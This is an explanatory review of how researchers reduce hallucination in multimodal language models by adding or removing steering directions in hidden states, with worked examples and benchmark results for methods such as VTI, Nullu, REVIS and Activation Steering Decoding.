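# Mitigating hallucination in multimodal language models by editing hidden states

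## Hallucination in multimodal models and what it means to edit a hidden state

A multimodal language model takes text and images as input, and in some cases audio or video, and answers in text. Its answers are usually fluent, but they sometimes include content that the input image contradicts or does not support, which researchers call hallucination. Many remedies involve further training or change how the model picks its words. Others leave the trained weights unchanged and alter the numbers the model computes while it produces an answer.

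The easiest way to see what those numbers are is to follow one image through a model. An imaginary photograph shows a small kitchen with a refrigerator, an oven, a sink, a microwave and a wooden bowl, but no chair. A user asks for a description, and the model writes: "A kitchen with a refrigerator, an oven and a sink, and a wooden chair beside the counter." This kind of mistake is common. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) compared the captioning systems of the day and found that they invented furniture more than any other category, at 20 to 50% of all invented objects.

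### From the photograph to the next word

Most open multimodal models consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, is a useful example because its design is simple. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) gives its dimensions. The vision encoder, a 24-layer network called CLIP, takes a picture of 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into 576 (24 × 24) square patches, each 14 pixels wide. It turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The projector, a small two-layer network, converts each of these vectors into the kind the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna-7B, has 32 layers.

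From here on, the model handles patches and words as tokens in one sequence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, write the starting point as h⁽⁰⁾ = concat(E_v(V), E_x(X)), where V is the image, X is the prompt, and E_v and E_x turn them into vectors. Each layer then updates the whole sequence. A hidden state is the vector for one token position at one layer. The patch that shows the kitchen sink therefore has a hidden state after each of the 32 layers, as does every word of the prompt and the caption.

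Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the hidden state at each position as a running sum, known as the residual stream, which consists of the starting vector plus the vectors added by every component so far. As *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains, the feed-forward block processes each position separately, while an attention head takes in the states at the current position and all earlier ones. The sink can therefore affect the caption only through attention heads, which carry information from the image positions to the positions where the model generates the words. No single head seems to carry most of this information. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling heads one at a time in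 LLaVA-1.5-7B made no significant difference for most samples.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the model picks a word, appends it to the sequence, and runs again. When the caption has reached "and a wooden", both "chair" and "bowl" have high scores, and the model picks "chair". This error can lead to others because later words now depend on "chair". Rohrbach and colleagues ran one captioning model twice, once normally and once with a ban on naming objects absent from the image. The words after the invented object differed between the two versions 47.3% of the time.

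People can partly read the hidden states in the middle of this process, usually with the logit lens, which applies the final scoring step to a hidden state from an earlier layer and shows which words score highest. In one photograph in *Encoded but Unused* (2026), patches showing a plate gave nothing useful in the early layers but gave "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward. Patches showing a hat or a bowl gave the right noun almost from the start. These readings are only correlations, but there is also causal evidence. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that removing the tokens at an object's location hurt identification of the object more than removing a similar number of random tokens. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026) uses drawings that people can see as either of two animals, and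 reports that setting the tokens for one animal to zero cut the probability of its name to almost nothing.

So a hidden state in the kitchen example can hold quite specific information, such as what the object is and what colour it is. An edit has to change that same vector.

### What can be wrong, and why

The invented chair is a hallucination of existence. The same caption could also have called a white refrigerator black (attribute), mentioned three bowls where there is one (count), put the microwave to the left of the sink when it is on the right (position), or had the bowl sitting in the sink when it stands beside it (relation). Some researchers treat count as an attribute, and position overlaps with relation. An image's fine-grained visual semantics are the facts about which objects it shows and their attributes, counts, positions and relations. These are distinct from whether an answer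 is faithful, since a caption with an extra chair and a caption with a black refrigerator are both false but need largely different repairs.

Researchers usually give one of two explanations for such errors. The older one is that the model follows patterns in language instead of the image. Text about kitchens often mentions chairs, so "chair" is a likely word whatever the photograph shows. To test this, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. They then checked which model's errors the captioning models' errors resembled. Captioning models that hallucinated more made errors like those of the text-only model. One wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" about a picture with no fork, and "fork" was the text-only model's top guess at that position.

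Larger models show the same pattern. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested four of them and found that about half of the objects the models invented for each image were among the ten most frequent in COCO, the collection of everyday photographs that supplied much of the training data. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, found that as they added noise to a picture of a black banana, "black" became less probable and the models came to favour "yellow" and "green".

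The other explanation is that the model misperceives the image. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) found that slight perturbations that preserved an image's meaning still changed about 15% of the vision encoder's features a great deal. Averaging the features over many noisy copies of an image reduced hallucination, while adding noise without averaging increased it. In *Beyond Language Priors*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) intervened on the encoder directly. With noise, lower resolution or a weaker encoder, average accuracy on questions about whether an object is present fell from 0.842 to between 0.739 and 0.822. A stronger encoder raised it to 0.864. They argue that the language explanation fits long captions better than short answers, because a short answer has little preceding text for the model to continue out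 of habit.

Poor perception and habit probably both cause hallucination, in proportions that depend on the model and the task. Poor perception also leaves more room for habit, and the black banana is arguably evidence for both. The encoder experiment is good evidence that perception matters, but a better encoder raised accuracy by only about two points and left nearly 14% of the answers wrong.

### The edit itself

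In its general form the edit is one line:

h' = h + αv

Here h is a hidden state, the steering vector v is a vector of the same length, and the steering strength α is a number that sets how far h moves along v. Most methods compute v by taking hidden states from runs that differ in faithfulness or visual evidence and subtracting one from another. Others get it from a probe, a small classifier trained to detect untruth. In the version Zhang and colleagues describe, the model adds αv to every token's hidden state at a given layer. Liu and colleagues edit hidden states in the layers of both the vision encoder and the language model, with a separate vector and strength for each, and try strengths from 0.1 to 1.0.

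The edit's effect is easiest to calculate at the last layer. A word's score is the dot product of the hidden state and that word's row u in the scoring matrix, so (leaving aside a rescaling step) the edit changes the score by α(u · v). Suppose "chair" scores 3.0 and "bowl" 2.8, and the edit lowers "chair" by 0.5 and "bowl" by 0.1. The scores become 2.5 and 2.7, so the caption continues with "bowl", which is in the photograph. But u is the same for every photograph, so if v is also fixed in advance, the edit lowers the score of "chair" by 0.5 even when the kitchen does contain a chair.

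The effect of an edit is less fixed at earlier layers, because all the later heads and feed-forward blocks take the edited state as input and their response depends on what else is in it. The same edit can therefore have different effects on different images. This is one reason to edit in the middle of the network, but it also makes side effects harder to predict.

Retraining changes the weights, so it affects every later answer until someone trains the model again. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on pairs of images that differ only by a tiny perturbation that flips the model's answer. They needed 0.9% of COCO, and the resulting model runs at its normal speed. Editing hidden states leaves the weights unchanged, so setting α to zero restores the original model, and an operator can change α from one request to the next. Papers often call such methods "training-free", which slightly overstates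 the case. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, points out that reproducing a method on a frozen model may still require fresh calibration data. Liu and colleagues, for instance, compute their vectors from 50 examples, each an image with a faithful and a hallucinated caption.

Contrastive decoding also leaves the weights alone, but it acts on the token scores after the last layer has finished. In the version by Leng and colleagues, the model processes the prompt twice, once with the real photograph and once with a noisy copy, and combines the scores:

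adjusted score = (1 + w) × score with the photograph − w × score with the noisy copy

They set w to 1. Suppose that with the noisy copy "chair" still scores 2.9, because it depends little on the picture, while "bowl" drops from 2.8 to 1.0. The adjusted scores are 2 × 3.0 − 2.9 = 3.1 for "chair" and 2 × 2.8 − 1.0 = 4.6 for "bowl". A further rule excludes any word whose original probability was less than a tenth of the top word's, since the subtraction could otherwise favor nonsensical words. Unlike a fixed steering vector, the contrast is specific to this photograph. But it requires a second pass through the model for every word, as *First Logit Boosting* (2026) notes, whereas adding a ready-made vector takes almost no extra computation.

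### How researchers count hallucinations

Three benchmarks recur in nearly all of this work. POPE, which Li and colleagues introduced, consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Each image gets six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects come from one of three splits:

- In the random split they are any objects not in the image. For the kitchen that might be a surfboard.
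- In the popular split they are the objects most frequent in the whole dataset that this image happens to lack, such as a person.
- In the adversarial split they are the absent objects that most often appear together with the ones present. For a room with an oven and a sink, a chair is an obvious candidate.

*Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses the standard set-up of 500 images per split. In Xu and colleagues' runs, unmodified LLaVA-1.5 scored 88.5% on the random split, 86.2% on the popular one and 77.9% on the adversarial one, which is the order one would expect if habit plays a part.

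POPE leaves open what a model writes when it can choose its own words. For that, researchers use CHAIR, the pair of scores that Rohrbach and colleagues devised for captions. A program looks for mentions of 80 kinds of COCO object, with a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person, and compares them with the objects that human annotators marked in the image or named in their own captions. CHAIR_I is the share of mentioned objects that are invented. CHAIR_S is the share of captions with at least one invented object. Here is a small made-up test set:

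| Photograph | Objects the caption mentions | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | refrigerator, oven, sink, chair | chair |
| Street | car, bus, person | none |
| Beach | person, surfboard, dog, umbrella, boat | umbrella, boat |
| Desk | laptop, keyboard, mouse, cup | none |

The captions mention 16 objects, 3 of which are invented, so CHAIR_I is 3/16, or 18.8%. Two of the four captions contain an invented object, so CHAIR_S is 50%. Lower is better for both. The wooden counter in the kitchen caption doesn't affect either score because "counter" is not one of the 80 objects.

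A model could get a perfect CHAIR score by writing very little, so careful papers also report coverage, the share of the objects in the image that the description mentions. Coverage is usually labeled "recall" in tables of CHAIR results. The kitchen has five objects and the caption names three, so its coverage is 60%. The caption "A kitchen with a sink" has no hallucination and a coverage of 20%.

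POPE and CHAIR measure only existence, while *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also covers attributes and relations. It has 1,004 images, annotated with 337 kinds of object. The captioning part yields a CHAIR score and a coverage score. It averages CHAIR over captions instead of pooling all the objects, so the four captions above would get 16.3%. The yes/no part has 4,924 questions on existence, 7,628 on attributes and 1,664 on relations. Attributes include states (such as colour and shape), actions and number. The relation questions test only whether two objects are in direct contact, so AMBER can detect a mistake about the bowl being in the sink, but not one about which side of the sink the microwave is on. MME, a broader test of multimodal models that Leng and colleagues also use, has a section on position.

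POPE and AMBER also calculate precision and recall for opposite answers. Recall is measured on questions whose right answer is "yes" in POPE and "no" in AMBER. A model that always answers "yes" therefore has perfect recall on POPE and zero recall on AMBER.

LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4V both did better on existence questions than on questions about attributes or relations. LLaVA-1.5 had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 83.3 on existence, 64.6 on attributes and 65.6 on relations. GPT-4V, the strongest model Wang and colleagues tested, scored 94.5, 82.2 and 83.2. Because POPE tests existence questions, a good POPE result shows that a method works on the type these models already found easiest.

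### Where things stand in late 2026

Work on internal edits is growing quickly. Huang's review covers 116 works on language models in general and places 48 of them under internal states, including 29 from 2026, though Huang notes that the count partly reflects the review's emphasis. All of these methods need access to activations, while contrastive decoding can work with only token scores and checking a finished answer needs only the text. The companies behind the strongest models do not let outsiders change hidden states, so outside researchers test their edits on models with downloadable weights.

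These models are often old. LLaVA-1.5 dates from October 2023, when *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) presented it as an affordable baseline for future research, and it has served as one since. Liu and colleagues used it in 2024 with InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, the same three models that Leng and colleagues had used the year before. In 2026 Xu and colleagues still chose LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 for fair comparison with earlier work, and added the newer Qwen2.5-VL. Reusing older models makes comparisons easier, but it is unclear how much the results reveal about current models.

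The public evidence about the strongest models comes from their answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of them with an image. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths, at 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects, at 23%. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon ran at low instead of high effort, its reliability score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3.1 on vision.

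Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the 73% is not a rate for everyday use. The figure also depends on the test. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) covers 24 models and uses tasks that require more inference from what is visible. In that study, perception accounted for 53% of failures, and misidentifying an object, a person or a role accounted for 20% of all failures. Models therefore still make mistakes about what is in the picture, but POPE and CHAIR do not measure position or count, the two largest groups in Kelly and colleagues' results.

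The label "visual perception" in these results also does not settle what causes the errors. Kelly and colleagues had another language model sort the errors by reading the question, the image, the right answer and one failed response. A second model gave the same label in 84% of cases, so the sorting is fairly consistent. But neither model had access to hidden states, and a miscount that begins in the vision encoder looks the same in the written response as one that comes from learned language patterns.

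## Building a correction from mean differences between activations

Most methods compute the vector v in h' = h + αv from the difference in hidden states between two runs of the model, one more faithful to the image than the other. The two runs form a contrast pair, and averaging the differences over many pairs gives a mean shift.

### From contrast pairs to a vector

The procedure has five steps:

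1. Collect contrast pairs. One half of a pair might be a photograph with a true caption, and the other half the same photograph with a caption that adds a chair.
2. Run the model on both and record its hidden states. The captions already exist, so the model only processes them and doesn't choose any words. Researchers usually keep one vector per layer, either from the last token or averaged over all tokens.
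3. Subtract the hallucinated state from the faithful one at each layer.
4. Average the differences over all pairs, or take their first principal component, which is the single direction that accounts for most of them.
5. When the model answers a new question, add α times the result to its hidden states.

A hidden state in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 4,096 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic:

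| Photograph | Faithful state | Hallucinated state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | (5, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Street | (1, 4) | (−1, 5) | (2, −1) |
| Beach | (6, −2) | (2, −2) | (4, 0) |

The mean difference is ((3 + 2 + 4)/3, (1 − 1 + 0)/3) = (3, 0). The three photographs have very different states, but subtraction removes whatever both halves of a pair share, such as the fact that the picture shows a beach. The first number is large and positive in all three differences, so its average is too, while the second numbers cancel. If a new photograph has the state (2, 3) and α is 0.5, the edit changes that state to (2, 3) + 0.5 × (3, 0) = (3.5, 3).

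The principal component depends on whether the mean is subtracted first. Without subtraction, the first component of the three differences is about (0.999, 0.037), almost the same direction as the mean. Standard principal component analysis subtracts the mean, which leaves (0, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, 0). The first component of these is (0.71, 0.71), 45 degrees from the mean, because it describes how the pairs differ from each other rather than what they have in common. A principal component also has no inherent sign, so someone has to decide which direction along it is "faithful".

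### What the two runs differ in

The vector's meaning depends on what changes within a pair. Often the image stays the same and only the caption changes. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and Zou, 2025, the published version of the 2024 preprint) uses such pairs in the textual half of its method, and *Nullu* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also changes only the caption. Both use GPT-3.5 to help produce the hallucinated captions.

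Such captions can differ in more than accuracy. In the example Liu and colleagues give, the faithful caption has 132 words and the hallucinated one has 79. The hallucinated caption adds a water bottle, but it also leaves out two benches, reorders the scene and describes another man's activity as "uncertain". The difference between the two hidden states includes all of these changes.

Su, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering Decoding*, use the model's own mistakes instead. They have the model describe 1,000 COCO photographs and check each sentence for objects that the annotators did not mark. If a sentence names one, they label every token in it as hallucinated, so in "There is a wooden chair beside the counter" the word "counter" gets the same label as "chair". The tokens don't come in matched pairs, so the vector is the mean activation of all faithful tokens minus that of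 all hallucinated ones. The errors are realistic, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Su and colleagues found that hallucination increases with caption length and rises sharply at around 80 tokens. Hallucinated tokens therefore probably come later on average, and the vector may partly separate early tokens from late ones.

A correction vector can also be built by changing the image instead of the caption. Liu and colleagues average the encoder's states over many masked copies of a photograph and subtract the state for the clean photograph. The contrastive decoding of Leng and colleagues also compares clean and corrupted images, but it moves away from the corrupted version, whereas this vector moves towards the average of many. These opposite directions are compatible because one noisy copy loses evidence, while an average over many copies may keep the features that survive any particular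 corruption. If so, the vector represents stability under corruption, which is only indirectly connected to truth.

Finally, *REVIS* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the same true caption with and without the photograph. Because the text is identical, the wording cancels exactly when the activations are subtracted. The resulting direction roughly represents "there is an image", which is also different from "the caption is true".

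### Separate directions for the encoder and the language model

The method of Liu and colleagues, visual and textual intervention (VTI), uses two sets of vectors. For the visual set, they make 50 randomly masked copies of each example photograph and compute, at every layer and patch position of the vision encoder,

Δ = average of h over the 50 masked copies − h for the clean photograph

They then take the first principal direction of Δ over all example photographs to discard what is specific to any one of them. It is a little unclear how much of each photograph the masks cover, because Liu and colleagues describe masking "a few patches" in the preprint, but both versions give a mask ratio of 0.99. Taken literally, a ratio of 0.99 would leave about six of LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches visible in each copy, and the average would contain much less about the photograph than one might expect.

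Liu and colleagues find that plain averaging loses information. A linear classifier identified ImageNet categories from the averaged features correctly only about 62% of the time. Adding the precomputed vector to a clean image's features made them more stable, with little loss of classifier accuracy.

The textual vectors come from pairs of captions. Liu and colleagues record the hidden states at the last token, the only position that covers the whole caption, and again take the principal direction. They add the visual vectors to the vision encoder and the textual vectors to the language model, in both cases at every layer and position.

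The vectors come from 50 or 80 COCO examples (the paper gives both numbers) and stay the same for every test. Liu and colleagues used strengths of 0.4 for captions and 0.9 for MMHAL-Bench, a set of 96 questions whose answers GPT-4 rates.

On POPE, VTI raised average accuracy from 79.8 to 86.5% for LLaVA-1.5, from 76.3 to 81.8% for InstructBLIP and from 83.5 to 85.2% for Qwen-VL. Contrastive decoding reached 82.3, 80.1 and 84.5%, respectively. Because half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, one can calculate from accuracy and recall how often a model says "yes" to an absent object. On the random split, this rate fell from about 10 to 5% for LLaVA-1.5 but rose from 3.0 to 5.3% for Qwen-VL, which means that Qwen-VL hallucinated absent objects more often after the edit. Its accuracy improved only because it recognised 78.8% of the objects that were present, up from 71.7%.

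Liu and colleagues tested the visual and textual vectors separately on captioning. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object (CHAIR_S) fell from 51.0% to 43.2% with the visual vectors, 41.0% with the textual ones and 35.8% with both, while captions became about 8% shorter. The combined drop is nearly the sum of the separate drops, which is some evidence that perception and language habits both contribute to hallucination. LLaVA-1.5's scores are too close to give much support to Liu and colleagues' suggestion that the visual vectors work better on CHAIR_I (12.7 against 12.9) and the textual ones on CHAIR_S (41.0 against 43.2).

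Some measurements of the model's internals fit the intended mechanism. The visual vectors reduced the variance of the encoder's features under five kinds of corruption, including blur and brightness changes. The textual vectors shifted attention from the generated text to the image tokens.

Liu and colleagues prefer the principal component to a simple average because of a test on MMHAL-Bench. The unedited model hallucinated in 61.5% of answers, compared with 58.0% using the average and 51.0% using the principal component. The two edits differ by only about seven questions, so the choice between them may matter less than it seems.

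### Steering both ways and contrasting the results

A small mean shift may do little, but a large one distorts everything else in the hidden state. Su and colleagues saw this when they simply added their vector to LLaVA-1.5. Accuracy on POPE questions about COCO photographs rose by up to 1.8 points at a strength of 0.3. The gains were smaller on two other image collections, A-OKVQA and GQA, where accuracy at a strength of 0.5 was about 3 to 3.5 points below that of the unedited model.

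Activation Steering Decoding runs the model twice for each word, once with the vector added and once with it subtracted, and combines the scores:

final score = (1 + w) × score with v added − w × score with v subtracted

This is the contrastive decoding formula, with two steered runs replacing the two photographs. Suppose that adding v gives "chair" a score of 2.7 and "bowl" 2.8, and subtracting it gives "chair" 3.5 and "bowl" 2.6. With ordinary steering, "bowl" would lead by only 0.1. With w set to 1, the final scores are 2 × 2.7 − 3.5 = 1.9 for "chair" and 2 × 2.8 − 2.6 = 3.0 for "bowl", a margin of 1.1.

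It is not obvious why this should be better than steering harder. If scores changed in exact proportion to the edit, the two runs would be equivalent to one run with the strength

(1 + w)α₊ + wα₋

where α₊ and α₋ are the strengths in the two directions. Su and colleagues got their best result with α₊ = 0.2 and α₋ = 0.4. With w = 1 that would amount to a strength of 0.8, well beyond the point where ordinary steering did damage. So the advantage has to come from the model's response not being proportional. Each run stays close enough to normal for the later layers to work properly, and the amplification happens only in the final scores. Su and colleagues explain it in much the same way.

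With both runs, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE rose from 85.1% to 88.0% for COCO, from 79.0% to 85.1% for A-OKVQA and from 76.6% to 83.5% for GQA. The COCO figure is somewhat inflated because Su and colleagues tried a grid of strengths on the same questions and reported the best result. But the gains on A-OKVQA and GQA are larger, even though the vector comes entirely from COCO photographs.

Qwen-VL-Chat showed the most striking change on GQA, where its F1 score rose from 67.7 to 82.2. The accuracy and F1 scores imply that the unedited model recognised only about half of the objects present, and the edited one about three quarters. Its rate of wrong "yes" answers rose from between 1 and 2% to about 7%, so the edit mostly corrected a tendency to say "no" too often. Accuracy alone does not show that LLaVA-1.5 changed in the opposite way on COCO, where its rate of wrong "yes" answers fell from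 roughly 21 to 11% and its recall from 92 to 87%.

Answers took only 12 to 19% longer, because a graphics processor can handle the second run at the same time as the first. Scores on six general tests of visual understanding mostly stayed level or improved slightly. The main limitation, which Su and colleagues acknowledge, is that the labels cover only COCO's 80 kinds of object. A sentence that gets a colour or position wrong therefore counts as faithful and pulls the "faithful" mean towards such errors. Anyone who implements the method should check the sign of the vector, because the formula, read with the paper's labels, reverses the order of subtraction described in the text.

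### Removing directions from the weights

A mean shift adds the same vector to every state, including those that were already fine. Nullu deletes directions instead. Yang and colleagues begin with pairs of captions for the same image, average each run's hidden states over its tokens, and collect the differences in a matrix with one row per pair. A singular value decomposition sorts directions by how much of the differences they account for. It does not subtract the mean first, so a shift that all pairs share will tend to appear near the top. The leading k directions form the columns of a matrix V, which Yang and colleagues call the HalluSpace, and the edit replaces the feed-forward weights W in layers 16 to 32:

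W' = (I − VVᵀ)W

Multiplying a vector by VVᵀ gives the part of it that lies in the HalluSpace. Multiplying it by I − VVᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, removes that part and leaves the rest. In the two-number example, let V be the single direction (1, 0). Adding 0.5 × (3, 0) moves the states (2, 3) and (6, −2) to (3.5, 3) and (7.5, −2), which are as far apart as before. Multiplying the original states by I − VVᵀ instead gives (0, 3) and (0, −2).

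Removal adapts to the state because it deletes the whole component along the direction, whatever its size, and there is no strength to tune. But if the direction also encodes information about the image in faithful states, removal deletes that too. Attention heads can also still carry the component forward, because removal applies only to the feed-forward blocks.

The edited model runs at its original speed, but an operator can't adjust the edit between requests without swapping weights.

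Yang and colleagues' method lowered CHAIR_S from 32.4 to 21.4% for MiniGPT-4 and from 22.9 to 15.6% for mPLUG-Owl2, another open model, with captions limited to 64 tokens. To interpret the deleted directions, they converted them into words through the model's vocabulary. The results included words like "background" and "middle", and overlapped with the words LLaVA-1.5 often uses when the photograph is badly distorted. They conclude that the HalluSpace contains language habits. This is plausible, although they chose the most representative directions for the comparison.

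Another of their tests is weaker than it looks. They took 100 photographs where Nullu had removed a hallucination and compared the original model's features with the edited model's. The differences lay in the HalluSpace about ten times as much as random vectors did. But the edit works by deleting the HalluSpace, so one would expect this result even if those directions had nothing to do with hallucination.

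They also connect Nullu to direct preference optimisation, a standard way to train a model on preferred and rejected answers. In a simplified model, the gradient used in this training contains the difference between hallucinated and faithful features that Nullu deletes. The gradient also has a term for the difference between the outputs, so the two methods are related but not equivalent.

### Separating the image from language habits

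Wu and colleagues developed REVIS after running VTI on Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model. VTI reduced CHAIR_S from 14% to 9% with captions of up to 64 tokens, but increased it from 31% to 35% with captions of up to 512 tokens. The score on MM-Vet, a test that combines several visual and reasoning skills, also dropped from 70.2 to 56.4. These results come from the developers of a rival method, and VTI might have done better at different strengths. Still, such a large drop on MM-Vet suggests that the vector contained more than faithfulness.

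REVIS tries to isolate the contribution of the image. It records the hidden state at the end of the text in five conditions:

| Image | Text | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | True caption | Visual vector |
| Yes | Hallucinated caption | Analysis only |
| No | True caption | Visual vector |
| No | Hallucinated caption | Language vector |
| No | Refusal, such as "I don't see any image here." | Language vector |

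The visual vector v_raw is the average state for a true caption with the image minus the state for the same caption without it. The language vector v_prior is the average state for a hallucinated caption without any image minus the state for a refusal. It is supposed to capture the tendency to guess. Wu and colleagues found that the two vectors point in similar directions in the deep layers, so strengthening the first also strengthens the second. They therefore subtract the overlap:

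v = v_raw − [(v_raw · v_prior) / (v_prior · v_prior)] v_prior

For example, let v_raw be (4, 2) and v_prior be (1, 1). The dot product of v_raw with v_prior is 6, and that of v_prior with itself is 2, so the formula subtracts 3 × (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1). This vector has a dot product of zero with (1, 1), so moving along it no longer changes the state's component in the guessing direction. Its length is 1.4, down from 4.5, because most of v_raw lay along v_prior.

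How well this works depends on whether v_prior represents guessing. Hallucinated captions are detailed descriptions, while the refusals are single sentences about a missing image, so v_prior probably also includes length and the choice between describing and declining. The projection would then remove those as well.

The projection seems to make the edit more stable. With v_raw, Qwen2.5-VL broke down at a strength of about 0.7, and its CHAIR score fell to zero only because it produced empty or endlessly repeated text. The projected vector allowed much higher strengths. REVIS also edits only a single layer, and only when the state points too far away from the visual vector. Without that condition, LLaVA-1.5 broke down even with the projected vector and kept repeating the word "until".

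At a strength of 1.5, LLaVA-1.5 described a photograph of a girl with a tennis racket only as "image.jpg". Wu and colleagues speculate that the vector encodes the general idea of an image. That would fit how the vector is made, by comparing an image with no image.

With vectors from 100 pairs, REVIS lowered CHAIR_S for Qwen2.5-VL from 31 to 25% and left CHAIR_I almost unchanged, at 8.1 and 8.2%. For six other models, including Qwen3-VL and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, CHAIR_S fell by 2 to 24 points. Each figure comes from only 100 photographs, so a six-point drop is a difference of six captions. The MM-Vet score for Qwen2.5-VL rose slightly to 72.2, in sharp contrast to VTI.

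On POPE, REVIS had the same side effect as VTI on Qwen-VL. On the adversarial split, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 87.1 to 87.8% and its recall from 79.9 to 86.4%, which implies that it wrongly answered "yes" for 10.8% of absent objects, up from 5.7%. A stronger signal that an image is present may make the model more likely to report objects, whether or not they are there.

### A vector from one example

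All the vectors so far are computed from recorded hidden states. Shi, Yang and Liu (2026), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, instead optimize one on a single photograph. They freeze the model, start from a random vector, and adjust it by gradient descent until the model is more likely to produce a good caption than a bad one.

Shi and colleagues choose the photograph by having the model caption each candidate several times, scoring the captions with CHAIR, and picking the photograph whose scores have the largest variance. They reason that the model learns little from a photograph it always or never captions correctly. The chosen photograph shows giraffes on a hillside. One of the model's captions describes two giraffes, and another adds an ostrich. They call this self-supervised because the model writes both captions, but the CHAIR scores depend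 on human annotations of the candidate photographs.

The vector minimises

−Σ log P(word in the good caption) − Σ log(1 − P(word in the bad caption)) + a penalty

If the model gives "ostrich" a probability of 0.9, that word adds 2.3 to the total, but at 0.1 it adds only 0.1. The formula applies to every word of the bad caption, including the correct words "giraffe" and "field", so the good caption has to offset some of the damage.

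Shi and colleagues optimise a vector with a penalty that keeps it near a reference point. A text-to-image model draws a picture from the multimodal model's caption of a photograph, so a hallucinated object, such as an ostrich, would appear in the picture. The reference point is a weighted difference between the encoded photograph and the encoded picture. After optimisation, they add the vector to all image tokens at one layer for every new photograph.

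The vector reduced CHAIR_S for LLaVA-1.5 from 53.0 to 28.8% and raised average POPE accuracy on COCO from 79.8 to 86.3%. The choice of example mattered mainly for coverage. Ten randomly chosen photographs gave an average CHAIR_S of 24.6%, about the same as the 25.8% for the selected photograph in that comparison, but coverage was 67.4% instead of 77.6%. The benefits were much smaller for Qwen2-VL, where the average of the two CHAIR scores fell from 14.9 to 13.3%. Shi and colleagues warn that the optimisation easily overfits with yes/no questions, making the model always give the same answer.

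The method starts from the observation that a vector from one image carries over to others. The evidence for this is weak. Before any optimisation, vectors from single random images lowered CHAIR_S from 53.0% to 51.4% on average, with a spread of 3.1 points. The results after optimisation are much more convincing.

All five groups report CHAIR scores for LLaVA-1.5, in percent before and after the edit:

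| Method | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTI, Liu and colleagues | 51.0 → 35.8 | 15.2 → 11.1 | 75.2 → 76.8 |
| Activation Steering Decoding, Su and colleagues | 51.0 → 40.0 | 14.7 → 11.3 | 82.8 → 82.0 |
| Nullu, Yang and colleagues | 20.4 → 15.2 | 7.1 → 5.3 | – |
| REVIS, Wu and colleagues | 54.0 → 30.0 | 15.8 → 14.2 | – |
| One-shot vector, Shi and colleagues | 53.0 → 28.8 | 14.0 → 7.7 | 81.0 → 77.3 |

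These results don't rank the methods, because the test conditions differed. Nullu's numbers are low partly because of the 64-token limit, and REVIS used 100 photographs while the others used 500. Dashes mark results without a coverage score, so it is hard to tell how much those captions left out.

### What averaging assumes

A simple model makes the assumption behind a mean shift explicit. Write the difference for pair i as

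dᵢ = s + eᵢ

where s is a displacement that all pairs share and eᵢ is everything else that differs within the pair. The average over N pairs is s plus the average of the eᵢ. If the eᵢ are independent and centred on zero, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so going from 100 to 1,000 pairs cuts it by a factor of about three.

This kind of noise doesn't seem to be the main problem. When Su and colleagues computed their vector from 100 photographs instead of 1,000, accuracy on POPE fell from 88.0% to 87.7%, and CHAIR_S rose from 40.0% to 40.4%. More data of the same kind would probably not help much.

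Adding more pairs also doesn't remove differences that recur across pairs. If faithful captions are usually longer than hallucinated ones, the average retains that difference in length however large N is. Removing it requires a better contrast, such as identical text with and without the image, or an explicit subtraction like the one in REVIS.

The assumption also requires a shared s to exist. Suppose half the pairs differ by (4, 0) and the other half by (0, 4), perhaps because they involve different kinds of error. The mean is (2, 2), so the correction moves every state half as far as it needs to go and equally far in a direction it doesn't need. Averaging dilutes the information specific to each kind of error, and the resulting vector doesn't show that this has happened.

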